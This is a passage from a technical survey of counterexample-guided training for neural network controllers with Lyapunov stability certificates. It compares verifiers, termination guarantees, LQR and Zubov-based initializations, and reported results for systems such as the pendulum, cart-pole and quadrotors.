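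The crude bound is loose because it pairs the largest V(F(x)) with the smallest V(x), though these occur at different states. α,β-CROWN gives a tighter bound by carrying linear functions of x through the network as upper and lower bounds, instead of single numbers. It can also bound many boxes at once. A box that includes the target remains a problem. In the crude version, its bound is positive however small the box is, and with a tolerance of one millionth, the box passes only if it extends no further than about 0.005 from the target. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target, where the bounds have to be tightest.

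They tested the two verifiers on the same models, which Wu and colleagues' code had trained. For the pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 11.3 seconds, most of it start-up time, and the mixed-integer verifier took 7.8. For path tracking the times were 11.7 and 13.3 seconds. The gap opened on larger systems: 129 seconds against 448 for the cart-pole, and 217 against 1,935 for PVTOL. (For PVTOL they used the faulty region for both, to keep the comparison fair.)

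Yang and colleagues kept the verifier outside the loop and certified controllers for systems with up to eight state variables, including a planar quadrotor that senses its surroundings only through a lidar. Verification took from about half a minute to nine hours. They conclude that counterexamples that take little compute to find are enough to guide training. Their results show that this can work but don't isolate the effect of removing the verifier, because Yang and colleagues also changed the stability condition and added regularisation. They could not certify the quadrotor under the older condition, so a faster search alone would not have been enough.

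Moving the verifier affects whether training ends with a proof. Wu and colleagues' loop ends only when the solver has proved the conditions, so a finished run comes with a certificate. In Yang and colleagues' version, training can end without a proof, when there are simply no known counterexamples.

The one-parameter example shows how an attack can miss a violation. If k = 0.59, just below the smallest correct value, the condition fails only where |x| is above about 0.99, which is 1 per cent of the box. Elsewhere the violation function is zero, so gradient ascent has no slope to follow. The attack therefore succeeds only if one of its random starting states falls in that 1 per cent. With 100 starting states, it misses the violation about 36 per cent of the time.

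An attack does better if it maximizes V(F(x)) − 0.81V(x) directly, without replacing negative values with zero. Wu and colleagues' gradient search uses an unclipped quantity of this kind. In this example, any start with |x| above about 0.73 would move to the edge of the box and find the violation, so 100 starts would almost never miss it. The other starts would converge to the target, a local maximum where the quantity is zero. With more state variables and a neural network for V, there may be many more such local maxima, and an attack that finds no violation may have stopped at them from every start.

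If the proof fails after training, one can resume training with any counterexample the verifier has found, or accept a smaller certified ROA, as Yang and colleagues do when they lower ρ. Using a verifier in the training loop would have exposed the problem earlier, but it requires a formal check in every round.

### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

The timings above are for software from 2019 to 2024. Since then, α,β-CROWN has become a common choice for neural controllers, and Li and colleagues wrote their 2026 tutorial to introduce it to control engineers.

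It also has a benchmark in an annual contest between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a set of Lyapunov problems, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, for a planar quadrotor whose controller they trained with Shi and colleagues' method. In each problem, the verifier must prove stability on a random ring of states, where V lies between two given values. To avoid sines and cosines, the team replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network. Tools that handle only ReLU networks can therefore attempt the benchmark, but as with Dai and colleagues' certificates, a proof applies to the approximation and not to the original equations.

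Researchers are still developing exact methods for ReLU networks. *Hyperlyve* (2026) certifies Lyapunov stability exactly for deep ReLU networks, using parallel enumeration. SMT solvers are still used for small systems. For example, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height in a system with three state variables.

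Some recent training loops stop on a statistical test. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* ends when fewer than 1 per cent of the adversarial samples violate the condition and the store of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. This is a reasonable sign that more training of the same kind will not help much, but it does not prove that the condition holds, since both known and undiscovered violations may remain.

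## Does the loop have to end?

The counting argument that proves the sketching loop ends does not apply to control, where states and weights both vary continuously. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), a theoretical analysis of CEGIS, shows that the loop always ends when there are finitely many candidates but may not end when there are infinitely many. Researchers have since proved that some versions of the loop for control problems must end, but their proofs rely on assumptions that do not hold when training a neural network. Abate and colleagues, for example, say they cannot guarantee that the loop will end for their neural Lyapunov functions.

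### A run that never ends

The one-parameter example finished in two rounds because the verifier returned x = 1, the worst state in the box. But a sound verifier may return any state that fails. Suppose it returns the point halfway between the largest sample, x, and 1, while the learner still picks the smallest k its samples allow, which is 0.1 + 0.5x².

| Largest sample | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
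|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.505 | 0.551 |

Every new sample is a real counterexample to the previous k, and every new k is correct at all the samples so far. But after n counterexamples, the largest sample is 1 − 0.8/2ⁿ, which is always less than 1, so k never reaches 0.6, the smallest correct value.

From k = 0.505 onwards, the loop rejects controllers that work. V falls at every state in the box except the target, so every trajectory converges, but near the edges V falls by less than the required 19 per cent.

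*Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) describes a similar failure in a continuous version of rock-paper-scissors, where each round rules out one of infinitely many choices. The paper fixes this by ruling out every choice that the counterexample refutes. That alone would not help here, because each counterexample in the table already rules out an interval of k. The intervals shrink (0.16, 0.14, 0.085, 0.046) and together never cover the distance to 0.6. To guarantee that the loop ends, each round has to rule out at least some fixed amount.

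Better counterexamples would end this run, but they don't ensure that the loop ends in general. For program synthesis, *Are There Good Mistakes?* shows that always returning a minimal counterexample gives the loop no more power than returning arbitrary ones.

### Demanding a margin

One solution is to hold the learner to a stricter condition than the verifier checks. Suppose the learner requires |1 + 0.5x² − k| to be at most 0.85 at its samples, while the verifier still allows 0.9. The smallest allowed k is then 0.15 + 0.5x² for the largest sample x, and this k fails only at states where 0.5x² exceeds that sample's value by more than 0.05. Each new counterexample therefore raises the largest value of 0.5x² in D by more than 0.05. Since 0.5x² lies between 0 and 0.5 on the box, D holds at most ten states, whichever counterexamples the verifier picks.

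With the halving verifier, k takes the values 0.17, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.555. The next halfway point, 0.95, then passes. Any state that still fails pushes k above 0.605, so the loop ends after one more counterexample. A tolerance in the verifier also makes the loop end. If the original verifier had accepted violations of up to one millionth, the run would have ended after 21 counterexamples, with k very slightly too small.

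*Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) uses a margin for systems whose controller switches between a few fixed modes. Its V is a polynomial whose unknown coefficients are each limited to a finite range. With the margin, each counterexample provably rules out the failed candidate and every candidate within a fixed distance of it. Only finitely many candidates that far apart fit within those ranges, so the loop must end, either by finding a V or by running out of candidates.

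A margin can also rule out valid solutions. In the one-parameter example, a margin of 0.7 would require k to be at least 1.3 at x = 1 and at most about 1.2 near the target. A learner with samples in both places would find no solution, although k = 1 works. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan suggest halving the margin and searching again when no candidates remain. Each search ends, but the halving may continue forever if no V exists.

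The guaranteed upper bound on the number of rounds is also very large, on the order of dᵐ, where m is the number of coefficients and d depends on their range and the distance between candidates. With ten coefficients and d = 100, the bound is about 10²⁰ rounds.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's first version failed on most of their benchmarks because successive candidates and counterexamples were nearly identical. They fixed this by having the verifier search for a state that violates the condition by at least a set amount, and lowering that amount only when no such state exists. The loop then solved 17 of 20 benchmarks according to their results table, or 18 according to their text, in 1 to 36 rounds. The three failures in the table timed out after an hour, having reached only four, four and one rounds. dReal caused the timeouts, so a guarantee on the number of rounds would not have helped.

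Masti and colleagues prove that their loop for uncertain linear systems ends too, again because of a margin. Their counterexamples are possible plants, and the learner must leave some slack in the stability condition at each one. The slack cannot change faster than a known rate as the plant changes. Each new counterexample must therefore differ from all the old ones by at least a fixed amount, and the bounded set of possible plants has room for only finitely many such plants. The choice of first plant can affect the number of rounds but not whether the loop succeeds. If the loop fails, a smaller margin may still give a solution.

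### Choosing from the middle

The learner in the never-ending run always chose the edge of the allowed range. Suppose instead that it starts with the range from −100 to 100 and always chooses the middle of what its samples allow. At any one state, the allowed values of k form an interval. If the middle value fails there, that interval lies entirely to one side of it, so the counterexample rules out at least half of the remaining range. The range can never become narrower than 1.3, because every value from 0.6 to 1.9 is correct at every state. Since the range starts 200 wide, there can be at most seven counterexamples.

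In this example, one counterexample is enough. The first guess, k = 0, fails at every state except the target. Whichever state x the verifier returns, the middle of the new range is 1 + 0.5x², which lies between 1 and 1.5 and works at every state.

This is a cutting-plane method, a standard technique from convex optimisation. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) applies it to Lyapunov functions. The method searches for the coefficients of V, which is a weighted sum of r fixed functions, such as the squares and products of the state variables. It also needs a demonstrator, an existing controller or planner that supplies a control input at each counterexample. Once the state and the input are fixed, both "V is positive" and "V falls" are linear inequalities in the coefficients, so the remaining candidates form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid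 with flat faces.

The learner takes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope. When a counterexample cuts this centre away, the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remainder has at most 8/9 of the old volume. If each coefficient lies between −Δ and Δ, and the learner gives up once the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ, the number of rounds is at most

r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8).

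A quadratic V for the cart-pole, with its four state variables, has ten coefficients. If Δ is a thousand times δ, the limit is about 590 rounds, far fewer than 10²⁰. As with the margin method, asking for a large violation considerably reduced the number of rounds in practice but did not improve the proven limit.

If this loop stops without finding a V, no V built from the chosen functions both works with the demonstrator's inputs and leaves room for a ball of radius δ. A V that needs different inputs may still exist.

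The paper's verifier solves a simplified problem, so it may fail to verify a valid V. When this happens, it returns a matrix that need not correspond to any real state. The learner treats this matrix as a counterexample, and the proof of termination still holds.

In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) apply a cutting-plane learner to a system with an already trained neural network controller. The CEGIS loop searches only for a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. At a fixed state, the next state is a fixed vector, so the change in V is linear in the entries of P however complicated the network is. They prove that the loop takes at most on the order of n³/ε² rounds, where n is the number of state variables, if the valid choices of P include a ball of radius ε. If there is no valid P, the loop may run forever.

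In their example with two state variables, the controller had three layers of ten neurons. The loop found a quadratic V in 10 rounds and 9.8 seconds. A more flexible, piecewise quadratic V took 5 rounds and 51.4 seconds and certified a larger region.

Hsieh and colleagues extend the approach to systems with unknown equations. Their V may contain nonlinear functions of the state, such as tanh, as long as it is linear in the parameters. They quote a formula for the number of rounds after which the loop can declare failure. For a system with two state variables, their V has three parameters, which lie in a cube with sides of length 1. By the formula, it could take about 1.8 million rounds to show that the valid parameters contain no ball of radius 0.01. They stop the loop after 40 rounds. If it has not found a valid V by then, the formula guarantees only that the valid parameters contain no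 ball of radius 0.45, which is nearly the largest that fits in the cube.

The successful runs needed between one and seven rounds. In tests on eight polynomial systems, each with three sizes of region, 6 of the 24 runs reached a limit on time or samples. In all six, a separate check with the system's equations confirmed that the last candidate was a valid Lyapunov function, but the verifier could not prove this from samples alone.

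### What a neural network changes

Hsieh and colleagues compare eight approaches, five of which guarantee termination. The other three include Fossil and *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which both train neural networks. Each of the five guarantees depends on something a neural learner does not provide.

| Guarantee | Assumption that a neural learner breaks |
|---|---|
| Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan | The learner satisfies every sample by the margin, or proves that this is impossible |
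| *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* | V is linear in its coefficients, and a demonstrator fixes the input at each counterexample |
| Chen and colleagues | V is linear in its parameters, and the controller does not change |
| Masti and colleagues | The plant and controller are linear, so a change of variables makes the joint search convex |
| Hsieh and colleagues | V is linear in its parameters, and the closed loop does not change |

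The cutting-plane proofs need the set of correct parameters to be convex, so that the average of two correct choices is also correct. Even a single neuron that squares its input violates this condition. If V(x) = (wx)², both w = 1 and w = −1 give the valid function x², but their average, w = 0, gives a V that is zero everywhere. A counterexample to w = 0 rules out only that value. Larger networks have many such equivalent settings, and training the controller at the same time further complicates the dependence on the weights.

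The margin argument does not need convexity. If the weights are bounded, there is a limit L on how fast V(F(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) can change from one state to another. If training satisfied every stored sample by a margin ε, each new counterexample would be at least ε/L away from all the old ones. The box has room for only finitely many such states, so the loop would have to end. However, with room for 100 states along each of six state variables, it could take around 10¹² rounds. As with dReal, a fixed margin cannot hold close to the target, so training must exclude a neighbourhood of the target or use a margin proportional to V. The larger problem is that gradient descent may fail to satisfy the samples at all.

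The one-parameter example shows how training can stall. Suppose it starts at k = −1 with only the sample x = 1. The next state is 2.5, well outside the box. The smaller entry in the violation function is then ρ − V(x) = 2, which does not depend on k, so the gradient with respect to k is zero. The loss stays at 2, although k = 0.8 would solve the whole problem. Adding a sample at x = 0.2, where the violation depends on k, would restart training. If V were trainable as well, gradient descent could reduce the loss at x = 1, but only by raising V there relative to ρ. This would remove the state from the certified ROA without improving the controller.

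Even when training fixes the new counterexample, it may undo an earlier repair. If V must fall by 91 per cent in each step, then 1 + 0.5x² − k must lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and only values of k from 1.2 to 1.3 are correct. Suppose the verifier always returns the worst state, and the learner keeps only the newest counterexample and chooses the middle of the range of k that this counterexample allows.

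1. From x = 1, the learner picks k = 1.5. This is too strong near the target, and the worst state is now x ≈ 0.43.
2. From x ≈ 0.43, it picks k ≈ 1.09. This is too weak at the edge of the box, so the verifier returns x = 1 again.

The loop repeats these two rounds forever. If the learner keeps both samples, k can range from 1.2 to about 1.39, and the midpoint, just under 1.3, is correct everywhere.

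Most neural versions of the loop therefore store their counterexamples. This helps only at the stored states, because every weight affects V or the controller over a large part of the box. Storage isn't always necessary, either. Only the version of Dai and colleagues' method that kept no training set finished on their 12-variable quadrotor. It changed the weights in small steps instead of jumping to a new solution, which makes it easier to find a compromise between conflicting requirements.

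A timeout may mean that training stalled, that the loop kept finding new counterexamples, or that the solver was slow, and published failure rates do not distinguish between these causes. Abate and colleagues tried 66 combinations of network size and region size. Fifteen timed out, 14 of them with two hidden layers. The times for single-layer networks were erratic. For a region of radius 500, a network with 50 neurons took 12 seconds, one with 10 neurons took 72, and one with 2 timed out. The 50-neuron network took longer, 31 seconds, on the easier task of a region of radius 200.

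A run can fail even when a certificate exists. When Wu and colleagues reran Chang, Roohi and Gao's method on the pendulum, most runs failed, but the few that succeeded found a suitable controller and Lyapunov function.

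## Why does CEGIS need a special starting point, and can that need be removed?

Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so the result of a neural CEGIS run depends on the initial weights. Researchers therefore often start from a controller that already works near the target, usually a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which also provides a Lyapunov function.

### What LQR provides

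LQR replaces the plant with its linear approximation around the target, x⁺ ≈ Ax + Bu, where x and u are measured from their values at the target. Each step has a cost, xᵀQx + uᵀRu, and the engineer chooses the matrices Q and R to weigh distance from the target against control effort. The controller that minimises the total cost over all future steps is linear, u = −Kx, and the lowest total cost from a state x is a quadratic form, xᵀSx. Standard software finds S by solving the Riccati equation, then computes K from S.

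The function xᵀSx is a Lyapunov function for the linear model. It equals the total cost from x, which is the cost of the current step plus the total cost from the next state, so it falls in every step by exactly the cost of that step.

In the one-parameter example, the cubic term vanishes near the target, leaving x⁺ = x + u. With the cost x² + 2u², LQR gives S = 2 and k = 0.5. The next state is x/2, so V = 2x² drops to 0.5x², and the decrease of 1.5x² equals the cost of the step. On the real plant, k = 0.5 satisfies the stability condition out to |x| ≈ 0.89 and fails only near the edges of the box, so CEGIS has little left to repair. With the cost x² + u², LQR gives k ≈ 0.618, which satisfies the condition on the whole box before any training.

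A neural controller can start from LQR if one first fits the controller network to −Kx and the network for V to xᵀSx. LQR ignores torque limits and the plant's nonlinear dynamics, so its guarantee holds only near the target, and training must cover the rest of the region.

The linear formula must also include, as an offset, the control input u* that the plant needs to stay at its target, giving u* − Kx. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that Chang, Roohi and Gao's code omits this offset for the vehicle on a circular path, which has to keep steering to stay on the circle. Without the offset, the target is not an equilibrium of the closed loop, so a proof of stability there is meaningless.

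Reinforcement learning (RL) is the other common source of a starting point. It trains a controller by trial and error in simulation, so it can account for torque limits, but it doesn't give a ready-made formula for V like xᵀSx.

### Who starts from LQR?

Li and colleagues say that three papers, by Chang, Roohi and Gao, by Wu and colleagues, and by Yang and colleagues, rely on carefully tuned LQR or RL initializations. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*, the first version of Shi and colleagues' work, Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024) list the same papers and say they "required a special initialization" from LQR. Neither list includes Dai and colleagues' work. The description fits Wu and colleagues' path-tracking runs.

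Yang and colleagues use LQR differently, to choose the candidate states that their loss pushes the certified ROA to cover. They first sample states where the LQR Lyapunov function xᵀSx equals 1, which form an ellipsoid around the target. These candidates lie in every direction, so the ROA can grow on all sides, and they are equally far from the target as measured by that function. Yang and colleagues warn that irregularly scattered candidates could pull the ROA into conflicting shapes and make the stability condition harder to satisfy. Once training has reached a reasonable ROA, they can sample new candidates just outside it.

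With an observer, the paper adds a term eᵀP⁻¹e for the estimation error e, where P is the long-run variance of the state from another Riccati equation. So LQR influences the shape of the certified ROA through the loss, whatever the initial weights. The paper does not say that the weights start from LQR.

### How a bad start misleads the learner

If a controller does not stabilise the plant, it has no Lyapunov function, because any V that satisfied the stability condition on a region around the target would prove that every state in the region converges. So the learner can't succeed without repairing the controller. But to reduce the loss, gradient descent adjusts the control input to lower V at the next state, and if V has the wrong shape, this can make the controller worse.

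Suppose the pendulum is at rest at θ = 0.1 and V starts as θ² − θω + ω². This function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the version with a plus sign that worked earlier. If training minimises V at the next state, it settles on a torque of about −0.04, which is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling. The pendulum then moves away from upright at 0.05 radians per second, but V drops from 0.01 to 0.0075, so this state satisfies the condition.

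At the next state, (0.1, 0.05), the angle will grow to 0.1025 whatever the controller does, and no torque can bring V below 0.0079. Only a change to V can remove this counterexample. With the plus sign, the same training gives a torque of −0.11, which sends the pendulum back towards upright. An LQR start gets the sign right because xᵀSx measures the cost of bringing the pendulum back to upright, which is higher when it is already moving away.

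This mechanism follows from the definitions, and Li and colleagues report its likely symptom. They found that without a good starting point, training can't easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate until the run fails. They conclude that CEGIS can usually only refine a controller and Lyapunov function that already work.

### The certified region can shrink to nothing

Training can also remove a counterexample by raising V at that state until the state falls outside the certified ROA. If this happens often enough, the region becomes nearly empty, as Shi and colleagues warn.

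In the one-parameter example, suppose V = sx² with s trainable, ρ stays at 3, and the controller is stuck at k = 0.12, which works only for |x| up to 0.2. With s = 1, the candidate region is the whole box and the condition fails. With s = 75, every state with |x| above 0.2 has V of at least 3 and passes, so the certificate is valid but covers only a fifth of the box.

With no control (k = 0), every trajectory except the one at the target diverges, and no finite s gives a valid certificate. But if the verifier skips states within 0.1 of the target, as several methods do, s = 300 moves the whole candidate region into that skipped region. The condition then holds at every state the verifier checks, but this does not prove anything about stability.

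A bad start makes this more likely. If the controller sends a state far outside the box, the gradient may change only V, as happened in the stalled run in the previous section.

Yang and colleagues' candidate term counteracts the shrinking. Shi and colleagues replace the candidates with n random states x̃ from the box. If the fraction of them inside the region is below a chosen target, they add

(λ/n) Σ [V(x̃) − ρ + ε]₊

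to the loss, where λ is a weight and ε a small margin. (The paper prints the bracket as V + ρ − ε, which would penalise every sample. The form here matches the paper's description.) Once enough samples are inside, the term switches off.

This needs no LQR solution, but someone has to set the target fraction. Shi and colleagues tune only this setting for each system, making it as large as they can while training still works. They used 0.6 to 0.9 for the pendulum and path tracking, and 0.1 for everything else.

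### The training box can be too large or too small

A fixed box may contain states that no controller can recover. Suppose the control input in the one-parameter example is limited to 0.3 in either direction. Beyond |x| ≈ 0.84, the cubic term pushes the state outwards by more than 0.3 per step, so the state escapes under any controller. The older stability condition, which requires V to fall everywhere in the box except at the target, is then impossible to satisfy. If a continuous controller moves small states inwards, there must be a point between those states and the escaping ones where the state does not move, and V cannot fall there.

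The newer condition only requires V to be at least ρ at states that no controller could stabilize. Training still has to identify those states, and the loss doesn't distinguish them from states that the current controller merely handles badly. Yang and colleagues say the older condition failed on their planar quadrotor because the box has to lie inside the true ROA, and a large box in six dimensions may not.

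A small box causes the opposite problem. Take a cart that moves on a frictionless track with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction (the double integrator), and a box in which position and velocity each run from −1 to 1. At position 0.8 and velocity 1, the cart needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so it reaches 1.3 before it can turn back. The controller can easily recover from this state, but only by leaving the box, so the certified ROA has to exclude it. About 8 per cent of the box must be excluded for the same reason.

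A fixed box also limits the size of the certified ROA. In Shi and colleagues' pendulum experiments, the certified ROA fills 505 of the box's 576 units of area.

### Learning a start from simulated trajectories

Li and colleagues replace the LQR start with a training stage that runs before CEGIS and doesn't assume a working controller. This stage uses Zubov's theorem, which describes the true ROA exactly, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may certify only part of it.

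For a plant in continuous time, ẋ = f(x), they use the function

W(x) = tanh( a ∫ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt ),

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x, the integral runs over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the target along the trajectory. If the trajectory converges, the total is normally finite and W is below 1. If it never converges, the total is infinite and W is set to 1. The ROA is therefore the set where W < 1. Inside it, W satisfies a form of Zubov's equation,

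∇W(x)·f(x) = −a (1 − W(x)²) ‖x‖ᵖ,

so W also falls along every trajectory, which makes it a Lyapunov function.

For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges to 0 from any start between −1 and 1 and diverges from any start outside [−1, 1]. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²). This is 0 at the target, 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9, and 1 at the edges of the ROA, x = ±1.

W is useful at the start of training because, unlike a Lyapunov function, it exists even when the closed loop is unstable. It equals 1 at any state from which the trajectory fails to converge, so the learner can fit V to the current controller's behavior in simulation.

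Li and colleagues pass the output of V's network through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. The first stage then repeats four steps.

1. **Choose states on both sides of the boundary.** Gradient descent on the states moves one batch into the set where V is below a threshold c close to 1, and another batch to where V is as near to 1 as possible.
2. **Fit V.** Training reduces the error in Zubov's equation. It also compares V with the integral along a short simulation, and uses V itself at the end of the simulation for the rest of the integral. In practice about 50 steps of a thousandth of a second are often enough, so nobody has to simulate each trajectory until it converges.
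3. **Improve the controller.** With V held fixed, training changes the controller so that V falls faster along the motion.
4. **Update the box.** At regular intervals, the program simulates longer trajectories from states inside the current region.

The two batches in step 1 prevent the ROA from shrinking or stalling. If all the samples lie outside the region, training may collapse it towards the target, and if they all lie inside, nothing makes it grow. Random sampling can provide both kinds of sample in two dimensions, but not in many more dimensions. For the cart-pole, the final ROA fills less than 1 per cent of the training box, so nearly every random state would fall outside it.

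In step 4, the box grows to include the furthest states that the converging trajectories reach, and then grows again by a fixed factor. For the cart on its track, this automatically extends the box to cover the overshoot to 1.3. If no trajectory converges for many rounds, the program enlarges the box anyway. For the double integrator, the box started at ±1 in both variables and ended at ±27.6 for position and ±9.6 for velocity.

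The second stage is CEGIS, which uses a gradient attack to search for violations and keeps the worst ones in a buffer of limited size. Additional loss terms keep V near its earlier value at the target and near 1 at the edge of the box, so that the repairs don't reshape the whole region.

A sigmoid never reaches zero, so V is not zero at the target, and small violations near the target are unavoidable. Li and colleagues therefore verify only the states where V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, and also check that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box. Together these checks prove that any trajectory starting where V ≤ c₂ enters the set where V ≤ c₁ and stays there. In their examples, that inner set is under 0.1 per cent of the ROA. This result is better than excluding a cube around the target and proving nothing about behaviour inside it, but weaker than a proof of convergence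 to the target.

### How much larger are the regions?

Li and colleagues ran their method and three earlier ones, each five times on every system it could handle. Their method succeeded in every run, judged by the checking standard listed in the last column.

| System | State variables | Largest average ROA, earlier methods | Average ROA, two-stage method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
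| Pendulum, limit 8.15 mgl | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Pendulum, limit 1.02 mgl | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Proof |
| Path tracking, looser limit | 2 | 24 | 122 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| PVTOL | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | Gradient attack |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient attack |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | Gradient attack |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | Simulation |

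The abstract gives the improvement as between 5 and 150,000 times. Compared with the best earlier method on each system, the smallest improvement is about 2.3 times, for the double integrator. The 150,000 figure is for the planar quadrotor, where the region is about seven times as wide in each of six directions (7.3⁶ ≈ 150,000).

Much of the gain comes from the larger training box. The planar quadrotor's ROA has about 2,400 times the volume of the box that Yang and colleagues used, so no method confined to that box could have matched it. For the pendulum with the looser limit, the ROA is five times the area of the fixed box. However, the pendulum's final training box allows speeds up to 120 radians per second, or 19 turns per second, so some of the extra area may be of little practical use.

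The comparison is also uneven because all the earlier methods work in discrete time, and because the planar quadrotor figures compare a formally verified region with one where a gradient attack merely found no counterexamples. For the larger region, Li and colleagues could prove only that trajectories starting where V ≤ 0.2 stay there, and this took α,β-CROWN 58 hours. Their largest full proof, for the cart-pole, took 21 hours. On the two-dimensional systems, α,β-CROWN took about four seconds or less, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours.

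With 12 state variables, the first stage consistently produced a working controller, and more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. But after a prolonged CEGIS stage, longer gradient attacks still often found counterexamples, so a good starting point was not enough for CEGIS to reliably eliminate them in this case.

### What happens without the first stage?

Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. When they skipped the first stage and ran only CEGIS with the expanding box, every run failed even the weakest test, which checks whether simulated trajectories from the supposed ROA converge. With the first stage alone, every run passed the simulations but failed under a gradient attack. Runs that used both stages with ordinary random sampling also failed every test.

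This is the most direct evidence that a CEGIS loop can depend on its start, but it is a harsh test of CEGIS in general because Li and colleagues designed their second stage to refine an existing solution. Its extra terms hold V close to its starting shape, which doesn't help if that shape is random. The box also grows along converging trajectories, and a random controller may have none. Yang and colleagues' loss, with its candidate states, might do better from random weights. Li and colleagues also didn't run their CEGIS stage from an LQR start, so the experiment doesn't show whether their first stage is a better start than LQR or just a more general one.

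The first stage also takes time. For the planar quadrotor, it took about 1.6 hours, and CEGIS took another 3.3. Shi and colleagues found that Yang and colleagues' training code took 8 minutes on their version of the system, though the hardware may have been different.

Li and colleagues still had to tune the weights of the loss terms carefully, although they picked most of their small starting boxes fairly arbitrarily. Too much weight on Zubov's equation tended to make the results worse, possibly because it interfered with learning everything else.

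### Scoring trajectories before the loop

In *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (American Control Conference, 2026), Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues also start from random weights and first train on simulated trajectories. Their method builds on an earlier loop by Wang, Andersson and Tron. Like Dai and colleagues' loop, it calls a mixed-integer solver in every round, so a start that needs fewer rounds saves a lot of time.

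Both methods use a monotonic Lyapunov network for V. Its basic form is

φ(x) = Σ cᵢ mᵢ(vᵢᵀx),

where the vᵢ are fixed directions that surround the target, the cᵢ are positive, and each mᵢ is a piecewise linear function that training may reshape but that can never decrease along its direction. V is φ(x) − φ(x*) plus a term that grows with distance from the target x*. V therefore rises along every straight line out from the target and has its only minimum there. The absolute-value form that Yang and colleagues use is also positive everywhere else, but it can have separate valleys, and a controller that follows V downhill could get stuck in one.

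But monotonicity alone doesn't make V a suitable Lyapunov function for a given plant. The misleading pendulum function θ² − θω + ω² also increases along every line from the target. Training must still find a V that the controller can make decrease over time.

The first stage does this with fulfilment priority logic (FPL), a way of combining several goals into one score. Each goal gets a score f between 0 and 1, and FPL combines the n scores with a power mean,

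( (1/n) Σ fᵢᵖ )^(1/p).

A low p makes the worst score count most. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 0.5, but p = −2 gives 0.14. A controller therefore can't make up for failing one goal by doing very well on another.

To score stability, the program simulates between 1 and 15 steps and measures how much V has fallen. The goal is a fall of 0.01 per step, or all of V if less than that remains. A trajectory that meets this goal scores 0.9, and one on which V doesn't fall scores at most 0.01. Another score rewards the pendulum for staying upright with little effort, and the other test system, a unicycle following a circular path, for ending close to the target. Gradient descent trains the controller and V together to raise the combined score, without calling the solver. Once the average score exceeds 0.98 or training completes a set number of passes, the program switches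 to the mixed-integer loop.

Abdelgawad and colleagues compare this with the same mixed-integer loop without the first stage, averaging five runs.

| System | Loop alone | With FPL first | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 min 56 s | 1 min 48 s | 94.7% |
| Unicycle | 4 min 1 s | 15 s | 93.8% |

The reported time saving of up to about 95 per cent is therefore relative to a loop that also finished and produced a working controller. In simulations, all trajectories converged with either method. On these two systems, each with two state variables, the good start saved time but wasn't necessary for success. The comparison didn't include an LQR start, so it doesn't show that FPL is faster than the usual shortcut.

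The FPL controllers also performed better, settling the pendulum in 13.8 seconds on average instead of 60.6 and using less than a quarter of the total control effort. But the first stage trains on measures like these, unlike the CEGIS loop alone, so the improvement may come as much from the added goals as from the better start. The authors also had to adjust by hand the scales that turn angles, effort and progress into scores. This requires knowledge of the plant, which is part of what makes an LQR start inconvenient.

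As in Dai and colleagues' work, the plant must be piecewise linear, so the proofs apply to a small ReLU network that approximates the real equations. The box stays fixed, and enlarging the ROA would require another procedure.

### Does the loop need LQR?

In the first version of their paper, Shi and colleagues wrote that earlier methods required LQR, while their own models train from random weights. In their 2026 text, they dropped that sentence and wrote only that Yang and colleagues chose their candidate states by referring to LQR solutions, which matches Yang and colleagues' own description. The narrower statement is easier to defend, because using an LQR start is not evidence that a method needs one.

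The starting controller does not have to come from LQR. In Wu and colleagues' path-tracking experiments, all runs with their mixed-integer solver succeeded, whether they started from RL or LQR. The RL start succeeded less often only with dReal, so the start can matter more when the verifier is slow.

The need for a prepared start seems to depend on the system and the method. The mixed-integer loop worked without one on systems with two state variables, while Li and colleagues' CEGIS stage failed without one on systems with four and six. A larger state space gives a random controller more ways to fail, which would explain the difference. But the two loops also use different Lyapunov networks and search for counterexamples differently, so the number of state variables may not be the main cause.

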